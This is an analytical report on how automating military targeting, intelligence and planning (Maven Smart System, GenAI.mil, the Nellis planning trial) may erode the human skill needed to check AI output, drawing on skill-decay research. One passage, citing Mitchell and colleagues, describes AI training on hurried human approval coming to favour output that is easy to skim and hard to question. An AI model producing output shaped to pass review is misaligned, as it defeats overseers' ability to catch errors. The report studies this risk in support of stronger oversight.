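# Loss of the human expertise needed to oversee automated military and strategic functions

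## What does it take to check an automated military system, and how could automation erode it?

Armed forces use automated systems to watch for missiles, sort intelligence, pick out possible targets and, increasingly, draft plans. For most of this work, they promise that a person will review the machine's output before anyone acts on it. That promise depends on having people who can tell good output from bad. These people learned to do so mostly by doing the work that machines are now taking over. Engineers have discussed this problem since the early 1980s, at first for industrial plants and aircraft. Military writers now discuss it for headquarters that use large language models, the software behind chatbots. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes AI as central to American warfighting. Its example is US Central Command, which used Anthropic's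 model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets.

### An officer with a plan to approve

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system built courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff prepares for a commander. The software took less than a minute, and its plans scored 97 percent for viability, meaning roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. But the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

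Suppose an officer receives a plan of this kind for approval. It sends eight fighters, four from the Air Force and four from an aircraft carrier, past a single KC-135 tanker on the way to the target. The distances are right and the tanker carries enough fuel, but half the fighters will have to turn back because the tanker cannot refuel them. Air Force fighters take fuel through a rigid boom and Navy fighters through a hose and basket, and on most KC-135s the ground crew has to choose between the two before take-off. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, but an officer who has scheduled tankers by hand would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

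To find errors in such a plan, the officer has to know:

- the physical limits of the equipment, including dull ones like fuel fittings;
- what an ordinary plan for this kind of mission looks like, so that an odd one stands out;
- where each input came from and how old it is, since a plan can be faultless on last month's map of air defences;
- how the opponent is likely to respond, and which losses the commander would refuse to accept;
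- what the software has left out.

The last item is the hardest, because a system's output doesn't show what was left out. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, AI systems now determine which data count and how options reach commanders. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, lists moral, human and contextual factors among those that such systems tend to exclude.

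Different specialists hold different parts of this knowledge. Intelligence analysts weigh images, intercepted signals and reports against each other to work out what is at a location, and say how sure they are. Targeting staff build the case for or against striking a place the analysts have identified. Their target file covers its exact position, function and legal status, the civilians nearby and a suitable weapon. An error in the file can be as simple as a wrong label on a building. Planners coordinate the timing of many actions. Much of this planning happens at the operational level of command, which *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes as the link that translates strategic objectives into tactical actions.

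Richards and Arrington explain that armies divide the work like this because no commander can absorb all the data. Each staff section holds part of it and maintains a "running estimate", its current judgement of its own area. Action officers do the equivalent work in the ministries and agencies behind the headquarters. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) lists their tasks as charts, papers, briefings and coordination between offices.

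### What verification capacity is

Verification capacity is the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated aid. The definition specifies the kind of error because nobody is good at catching every kind. An officer who notices an error involving a tanker may not recognise that a building in a satellite image is a clinic. The definition refers to the organisation because a single expert may be unavailable when a check is needed. It excludes the aid because otherwise we couldn't tell whether the people or the aid had detected the error.

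Authority to approve an automated system's output is different from the ability to check it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), effective intervention depends on both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Authority to approve provides only the control, so an officer can have full legal power to stop a strike but no way to tell that it should be stopped.

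Knowing how AI works is also different from being able to check its output. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-linked body, treats AI literacy as a strategic imperative in its handbook on the subject. An officer with that training can explain why a language model sometimes invents facts, and should be more suspicious as a result, but suspicion is not enough to identify which fact in a file is invented. JAPCC's *System Literacy* comes closer to describing the capacity to verify. It says that competence grows through exposure to the ambiguity and time pressure of real working conditions, and that classroom instruction alone does not produce it.

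Finally, situation awareness is an understanding of what is going on right now. A veteran planner back from a month's leave still has skills that took years to build but lacks situation awareness, which a briefing can restore in an hour or so. Gaube and colleagues tie situation awareness mainly to handover, where a person takes control from a failing system. They say error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Of these, practice can improve only the overseer's capability, so experience won't help someone reading a file that contains no clue that it is wrong.

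### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation erodes human skill, is about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest. The remaining tasks have nothing in common except that the designer could not think how to automate them. They come down to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

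Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in routine operation.

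Newcomers are in an even weaker position because, according to Bainbridge, people develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. She argues that those taught it in a classroom without practice will not understand or remember much of it. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand. She reports a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

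The operator still has to monitor the system. Vigilance studies have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where little happens effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. Where rules can fully specify a decision, the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can follow. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the organisation had found inadequate. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". She adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

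Bainbridge's argument may apply only partly to a military headquarters. It rests on reasoning and scattered studies, with no measurement of a workforce over years, and her operators had seconds or minutes to act, while a planner often has hours. She herself concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure, which makes the task she calls impossible somewhat easier. War brings the time pressure back. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official describes how, about two weeks into any conflict, staffs are running through their prepared target lists and the demand for new targets rises. Bainbridge's claims about learning and forgetting carry over better because they do not depend on how much time people have to act.

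*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission, so people start to approve without looking. They also have fewer occasions to seek evidence or consider doubts, and so lose the habit. The paper adds a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, further training can favour output that is easy to skim and hard to question, even though no developer wants this.

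The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws its evidence mostly from civilian settings such as software development and essay writing, and much of that evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task. The paper treats the user and the overseer as the same person, which is fair for a programmer with a coding agent. But an officer who reviews another section's output and still does some planning by hand may retain more of the skill needed for oversight than the paper implies.

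### Three routes to loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill in a workforce because a machine now does the work that required that skill. It can happen in three ways, which call for different remedies.

Automation could erode the ability to check these systems through skill decay, in which trained people fall out of practice. The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes officers who let AI frame problems and generate options, and whose skill shifts gradually "from thinking to supervising outputs". Their rank and qualifications stay the same, so their personnel files don't show the decline. Practice should restore much of the skill, because they once had it.

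Another is failure to form skill, where newcomers never do the work that teaches it. A military educator writing in War on the Rocks attributes the ability to get good results from AI to decades of prior knowledge and experience, and warns that students who take shortcuts will not be prepared to work with it on hard problems. They may not notice that they are unprepared. Modern War Institute's *Warfare at the Speed of Thought* warns of an "illusion of proficiency" in learners who can get answers instantly. This damages the training pipeline, the sequence of schools, junior posts and supervised work that turns recruits into experts, and the damage takes years to show. If a section of twenty experienced analysts loses two of them a year and replaces them with recruits who have only ever worked with the software, after five years it will still have twenty analysts, but only ten will be able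 to work without the software.

The last way an organisation can lose expertise is by abolishing posts, so that knowledgeable people leave and are not replaced, even if none of them has forgotten anything. Richards and Arrington favour smaller and more expert staffs. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and answers for it. They also recognise the danger, since spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. Their proposal has another problem if the officers who coordinate information learned their judgement in the posts that produce it, because cutting those posts would also cut off the supply of coordinators.

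### Automation bias is a separate problem

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag, can affect people whose skills are intact. Defense One reports research from the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

Giving the officer the same flawed plan with the aid switched off would separate the two problems. If the officer now finds the tanker error, the problem was bias, and a better procedure might fix it, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output. An officer who still misses the error lacks the ability to check the plan, and no change to the screen will supply it. The two problems probably make each other worse, since a person with no independent view has little basis for questioning the machine's output. Whether experts are better at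 resisting bad advice needs to be tested by experiment.

### Who is worried, and on what grounds

*How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) examines how the growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 20 August. The use of AI in training is important because it reaches people before they have developed the skills they could lose.

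Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains differently. He wants forces to remain able "to critique what we see from AI" and to avoid being fooled by a false presentation. Research for the Atlantic Council on NATO and military AI also identifies deskilling as a risk people already face as machines take over more tasks.

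None of these sources measures whether military staff are getting worse. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its users, and the former official it spoke to suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, and call its true impact on human cognition "unexplored". The worry about a decline is inferred from other fields and is therefore uncertain, but an armed force that does not look for a decline cannot rule one out.

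### The case for letting skills go

Automation has always made some skills obsolete, often without harm. Armies once employed people to compute artillery firing tables by hand. Electronic computers took over that work, and few people, if any, seem to think gunnery suffered. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places AI in a history of military automation that goes back to targeting experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. Canter, who has worked as an action officer in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, says the action officer's job has hardly changed since 1956 and calls this a dangerous failure to adapt. But he also thinks too much automation would weaken critical thinking, so for him the question is where to automate.

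The Nellis figures also support this side, because if unaided planners score 48 percent, their skill is an unreliable standard for judging a machine. The counterargument is that the trial compared only plan building, and building a plan in 19 minutes is a different task from spotting the flaw in a finished one.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That seems right, but it may be more useful to ask whether people can judge an automated system's work without the skill it replaced. They can with firing tables, because they can see whether the shell lands where the table predicts, and a second computer can repeat the calculation. A target file is harder to check, because a strike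 on the wrong building destroys it just as a strike on the right one would, and the crew may not be able to tell from the explosion whether the file was correct.

Many errors fall in between. The mismatch of tanker and fighters breaks a fixed rule, so an automated checker could catch it every time. For errors of that kind, a force could let most of the human skill go and keep a reserve of expertise for when the checker fails or is missing.

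## Which analytic and planning jobs are being automated?

How much human skill armed forces have stopped using depends on which tasks they have automated. Automation is most advanced in sorting images and intercepted messages, and in taking targets through the steps that lead to a strike. Machines have also begun to draft intelligence reports and, in trials, military plans. Far more people use automated tools for office paperwork than for any other task. A person still reviews or approves the result in nearly all of this work. There are few public figures on how many people the work now requires, and the best-known one comes from exercises.

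### Imagery, intercepts and written assessments

Analysts once searched drone video by eye, but software now does much of this work continuously, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied computer vision (software that picks out objects in images) to drone video. The essay describes a similar change at the National Security Agency, where software identifies speakers in intercepted communications and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can sift millions of intercepts and concentrate on the few that matter. At the CIA, a platform called OSIRIS summarises published material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot.

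Some of this work was never done by people, because no staff could have read millions of intercepts. But people did search video, and an analyst who has spent months watching uneventful footage knows what an ordinary street looks like. Someone who sees only the frames that software has highlighted can reject false alarms but is unlikely to notice what the software missed. The essay reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement".

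Written analysis has changed less so far. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers an April speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. Ellis said that in the coming years, AI "coworkers" in the agency's analysis platforms would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. He also said that they would not do analysts' thinking for them, which is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and deciding what they should be is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who edits an AI's draft of them starts from conclusions the AI has already reached.

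Ellis disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes the report as fully autonomous and adds that the agency tested 300 AI projects over the past year. People are meant to keep making the important decisions, and they still do the slow work around the analysis. According to the Cipher Brief essay, an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for a superior to approve the text. Some of this delay, which reformers see as inefficiency, is time spent checking the analysis.

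### Target development

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The software gathers data from satellites and other sensors and highlights images that may show a target, which an analyst then reviews. It passes the analyst's request to the people who choose targets, then to the unit that fires, and then back to analysts who assess the damage. Without the software, staff collect the data, match weapons to targets and seek permission by hand, with many chances for error. People still choose the targets and authorise the strikes when the system is used.

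Targeting has become much faster. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

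US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day. If the figure of 5,000 is right, the system could process far more targets than US forces struck. Choosing among thousands of candidate targets probably teaches analysts different things than building a few target files by hand.

Use of Maven is spreading beyond targeting cells. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has cited uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Most of these users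 presumably never work with target files, so the totals show how widely the software has spread but very little about how many people it has relieved of skilled work.

Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Stanley also said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This matters for any plan to keep a human reserve, because analysts who remember how to work without Maven may still be unable to do so if their old tools are gone.

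NATO has its own version, which reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026), although this is sometimes dated to August, when the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre posted the news. The phrase means that the software met the requirements of the alliance's operational command. NATO separately cleared it for classified networks and still has to extend it to subordinate headquarters. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users, served by an eight-person task force that is due to double in size. About 550 people used the system in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In one exercise this year, the system automated some of the scripting and the responses of the opposing force. Inventing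 a believable enemy takes experience, so the system is doing some of the skilled work in exercises that are supposed to produce experts.

Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave SIGNAL Media an example of an error that software can prevent. A country that shares a commercial image can mark it as not for targeting, and Maven can then keep it out of the targeting process. Enforcing that rule doesn't take years of practice. Lubecke also wants machines to pass data directly to each other, so that "the human can only get involved when they have to". But someone has to recognise when a human is needed, and a tag on an image won't help if the building in it has become a school.

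The Department of War (the Pentagon) developed its Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands and launched it in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department promises testing throughout and says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

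Automated analysis and planning systems affect which developments a commander hears about and which options are listed. To notice that an option is missing, an officer would have to form an independent view from the same intelligence, which is the work these systems are meant to spare staff.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco also writes in her study that, in exercises, XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US-led war that began in 2003. Many, she writes, regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. The corps had "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

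The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 20 are people who worked in the cell, while the 2,000 are people whose work benefited the cell. Probasco does not break down the larger number. If it includes analysts and support staff elsewhere, a fair comparison would add the people outside the corps's cell who ran its satellites, prepared its data and maintained its software. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and some of Probasco's interviewees thought the number was closer to 70. Probasco also does not specify which measure of performance the corps matched. Scarlet Dragon ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, which, unlike enemy forces, do not hide, move among civilians or shoot back.

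The ratio of a hundred to one is probably too high, though nobody can say by how much. Even a ratio of ten to one would leave far fewer people learning to find and vet targets.

Army leaders want to go faster still, with firing units making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to make them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to confirm that a box on an image surrounds a vehicle, but leaves very little to ask why the vehicle is there.

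In Probasco's study, soldiers contributed more than approval. They noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. This is an example of verification capacity in a group that had used and tested the software intensively. The study doesn't show whether soldiers who join later, and who know the images mainly through the software, would notice the same problem.

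### The planning trial at Nellis

Machines can now do some military planning, as a trial at Nellis in September 2025 showed. Air Force planners normally build a course of action by working out, for example, which routes a bomber could take and what refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance each route would need. According to the Air Force's account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), six industry teams and one from the host unit tested their tools with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. The tools weighed risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces.

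These figures compare the best tool's viability score (97 percent) with the planners' typical score (48 percent). Henley does not report the weaker tools' scores, the best planners' scores, how many plans were rated, or who rated them.

The machine's time of under a minute also excluded the time the vendor spent preparing the data. A headquarters at war would have to prepare the data itself, repeatedly, as reports came in late or contradicted each other. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Two weeks is also too short to learn what happens when planners rely on a tool for a year.

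Even so, favourable conditions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. On problems with clear constraints and clean data, the best software is very likely better than most planners at producing a workable first draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, the operator who called some of the results "80% solutions", had arrived sceptical but said the experience increased trust in the system. The "80% solutions" description does not conflict with the 97 percent figure, because a viable plan can still be unfinished.

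At a 97 percent success rate, about one in 33 of the machine's plans would be bad, compared with half of the planners' own. Someone reviewing the machine's plans would therefore rarely find an error, and Bainbridge thought people are bad at watching for rare errors.

The volume of AI output makes it harder to check. In an earlier trial in the same series, according to Executive Gov, AI produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, with accuracy on a par with people's. A planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours to read them. In practice people would see a shortlist, and the system that produced it would also need checking. In one case in that trial, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to 90 percent. A fault like that can spoil many plans if nobody notices it, but an expert who does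 can correct many at once.

### Staff paperwork

GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 for service members, civilian staff and contractors, mainly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's figures that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September, and that about half a million seemed to use it almost every day. Before the portal, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same month. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number who have ever used the portal, so the officials must be counting differently or working from different dates.

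The half million regular users matter most for skill loss, because people who hand over the first draft every day for three years might forget how to write a briefing. Some of the work is important, and officials have spoken proudly of using the portal to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Staff had also built 100,000 agents on it by the spring. Mazol says the most capable models will spread to the secret and top-secret networks, which would bring the same habits to people who handle intelligence and war plans.

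Canter divides an action officer's work into five stages: a requirement comes in, the agency assigns it to an officer, and the officer analyses the problem, produces a paper or briefing, and follows it through. A chatbot can most easily take over writing the paper. It can also propose a way to frame the problem, but the officer then risks losing more skill, because framing is the part that demands judgement. People still have to get a dozen offices to agree.

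### Staff cuts and their causes

None of this is evidence that AI has already eliminated military analysts' jobs. The official announcements of Agent Network, NATO's Maven and the Nellis results do not mention any job cuts. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is between two operations and does not show that anyone was dismissed. Richards and Arrington have only proposed a smaller headquarters, which they want the Pentagon to try at one site.

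Analysis can also shrink for reasons other than automation. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reports that the CIA's director is strengthening operations at the expense of analysis, and that analysts have noticed the change in priorities. This choice about the agency's purpose could leave it with fewer experienced analysts even if it had automated none of their work. Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff likewise remove knowledge, whatever the reason for them.

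Staff losses and automation may still reinforce each other. An agency short of analysts has a stronger reason to automate the remaining work, and the software would then make it easier to leave the posts empty. No one would record the original departures as a result of AI. Tracing the effect would require the agency to publish the tasks of each abolished post and who or what performs them now.

### How slow is adoption?

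Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data. He groups the obstacles under eight headings, including technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, testing and the difficulty of joining systems. To illustrate how slowly the military changes, he notes that the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. He also quotes the manager of an Army AI project, who said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A planning tool that needs clean data will work poorly under those conditions. Stanley says that the department also does not have enough computing power.

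Barriers to adopting automation should slow the loss of expertise, but perhaps by less than it seems. Steckler's main case is autonomous drones, which need factories and parts as well as code. He accepts that software alone is easier to build and spread, and that targeting and decision support may be easier to automate than other military work. The number of Maven users doubled in less than nine months during a war. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most of the remaining barriers. Staffs would then adopt new tools fastest and have the least time to practise without them.

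Canter describes a job closer to the work in question, that of an action officer, and says it has hardly changed since 1956. He says the technical tools to change it exist, but the shared concepts and guidance for using them widely do not. This is consistent with GenAI.mil having half a million near-daily users, because a chatbot can write a paper without changing the process the paper goes through. Whether officers keep their skills depends on who does the writing and the thinking behind it, so an officer whose duties look the same as in 1956 may still not have drafted a paper unaided since December 2025.

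## How fast do unpractised skills fade?

An officer who last drafted a paper unaided in December 2025 has now gone about a year without practice. Psychologists have studied gaps like this for more than a century, usually by training people on a task and retesting them after a period without practice. On average, people lose a lot of skill within a year, but most experiments lasted only days or weeks and used tasks much simpler than staff work.

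### The 1998 meta-analysis

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, searched about 3,600 citations and kept just over 50 articles. Each had to report people's performance at the end of training and again after a period without practice. After dropping 11 extreme results, they had 178 left, with a combined sample of 8,719. Most of these results came from laboratories.

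To combine a typing test with a tracking task, they expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The average losses were:

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
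| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

In the meta-analysis, longer gaps without practice went with bigger losses overall. But people tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week, presumably because the studies at each interval used different tasks. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that unpractised skills fade, but weak evidence about how fast they fade after the first few months.

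If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations means that the average person after a gap of more than a year would do worse than about 90 percent of people fresh from training. Arthur and colleagues describe such a person as performing at "less than 92% of their performance level" before the gap. They almost certainly meant that the average person would do worse than 92 percent of the newly trained, which matches their rounded headline loss of 1.4 standard deviations, and not that performance falls by only about 8 percent.

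A commander can't work out from a rank alone how many errors will get through. Suppose newly trained reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors on average. If their scores have a standard deviation of 8 errors, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations lowers the average to about 70. If the standard deviation is 3, the average falls only to about 76. Converting the effect size into a share of skill remaining requires knowing the spread of scores on that task.

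### Cognitive tasks and accuracy

Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, compared with 0.75 on physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 when researchers measured accuracy and 0.32 when they measured speed. Both results are discouraging for anyone who relies on people to check a machine's work, because checking is a cognitive task that requires accuracy.

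People can rehearse mental skills in their heads, but Arthur and colleagues counted this as practice and left out studies that included it, so their figure applies to people who stopped thinking about the task. A planner who still thinks through refuelling problems may lose less. Arthur and colleagues attribute their finding on accuracy to training. On many tasks, people stop making mistakes well before they stop learning, so a trainer who goes by the error count may end the training too early.

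Part of the gap between cognitive and physical tasks may be a gap between accuracy and speed, because 95 of the 109 cognitive results measured accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones. Also, 83 of the cognitive results came from artificial tasks. Some of the studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which few people have any reason to remember, according to Tatel (2023) in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*.

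Tatel's own meta-analysis is much larger, with 457 sources, but covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery or juggling. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on physical skills, using studies from the same period, accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations within a week. This suggests that much of the steep early drop in the original came from tasks like the nonsense syllables. Accuracy in physical skills did fall later, by a further 0.08 standard deviations a month across the full set of studies. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

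A third meta-analysis, Wang's 2010 dissertation *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, is probably the closest guide to staff work because it covered only skills relevant to organisations. It found that more cognitively demanding skills decayed more, though losses on complex tasks were only modest. Tatel reports Wang's estimate of the loss after gaps of three to six months as 0.71 standard deviations, which would put the average person below about three-quarters of the newly trained. Wang had no results for gaps longer than six months.

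### Reservists, sailors and doctors

These numbers matter to armed forces, which train many people for tasks that may not come up for years. Arthur and colleagues give the example of reservists. Some get formal training only once or twice a year, yet the military expects them to need little refresher training when it calls them up.

The 1991 Gulf War tested that expectation. The US Army recalled members of the Individual Ready Reserve, who had left active service but could still be called back. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up* records that the Army's personnel staff asked the institute to assess how far their skills had decayed, and received a briefing that April. The institute's researchers also studied how recalled infantrymen performed in training (Evans, 1992, *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT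 STORM*) and how combat engineers regained their skills (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*). A call-up is closer to the problem of a human reserve than a laboratory test is, because the Army needed these people to do their old jobs again at short notice.

An armed force can't retrain everyone in everything, so it also needs to predict which skills will fade first. The Army Research Institute worked on this too, and *Measuring Learning Transfer*, by the research organisation CNA, drew on that work when the US Navy's training command wanted to know which skills sailors were likely to lose between initial training and first use in the fleet. It found that the Navy had no uniform way to measure learning and decay over time, and noted that sailors may forget some skills because they never learned them properly.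 A single test after a gap can't show whether a skill faded or was poorly learned to begin with, and more refresher training won't fix a poor initial course.

In one Navy study that Arthur and colleagues describe, sailors took two courses in basic electricity and electronics until they had mastered them. When researchers tested them again 18 to 34 days later, the more able sailors had retained significantly more. All of them had met the same standard, so a course certificate is a poor guide to how long the skill will last.

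More recent evidence comes almost entirely from medicine. For *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020) looked for studies published since 2010 and kept 40 of the 882 articles they found. The review was part of a research programme initiated by the Dutch Ministry of Defence (ten Hove, 2022), but 39 of the 40 studies were medical, with participants such as doctors, nurses and medical students, and the other was about aviation. Most showed competence falling over time, and it fell faster in novices who did not practise after their initial training than in novices who did.

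### What slows the loss

One remedy is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after getting a task right. If a soldier needs ten attempts to complete a drill without error, another five is 50 percent overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun lost less of the skill. Their own analysis found little benefit, but it included only 30 results with any reported overlearning, and the amounts did not vary much.

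In Tatel's analysis, accuracy held up better when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, and an earlier test counted as such a chance, but speed showed no similar benefit. An annual test without the software might therefore preserve some skill as well as measure it, though Vlasblom and colleagues say researchers still need to work out the best interval between refreshers.

Measured skill loss also depends on how closely the test conditions match the training. In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was 0.94 standard deviations when the later test closely matched the original training and 2.07 when it differed, though the second figure comes from only four results. This matters for a headquarters where Maven has replaced the older tools, because if Maven fails, analysts will have to work in conditions unlike those they trained in.

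People probably remember how to do a task longer if they understand it than if they memorise the steps, though the evidence is indirect. Arthur and colleagues argue that a task is easier to retain when its parts fit together and people can organise it for themselves. Tatel found that performance generally faded more slowly on complex tasks than on simple ones. An officer who has memorised a checklist for tanker plans may forget the line about fuel fittings, but could work it out again if they know why a Navy fighter can't take fuel through a boom.

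### Why relearning is quicker

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained himself over 11 days. Another experimenter went back to the typewriter after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. Such studies had only one or two subjects each, but relearning took less time in all of them.

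Two older explanations for forgetting are that memory weakens with disuse and that things learned later get in the way of recall. On either explanation, some of the original skill remains, so someone relearning it has a head start over a newcomer.

But the first attempts after a long gap can still be bad. Tatel compares riding a bicycle, where an initial wobble does little harm, with resuscitation, where the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. In one study Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. In another, on tasks such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher, simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the skill. Fast relearning helps a force that has several weeks' warning of a war, but it won't help much if an officer has to approve strikes on the first night.

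### When the gunners did other work

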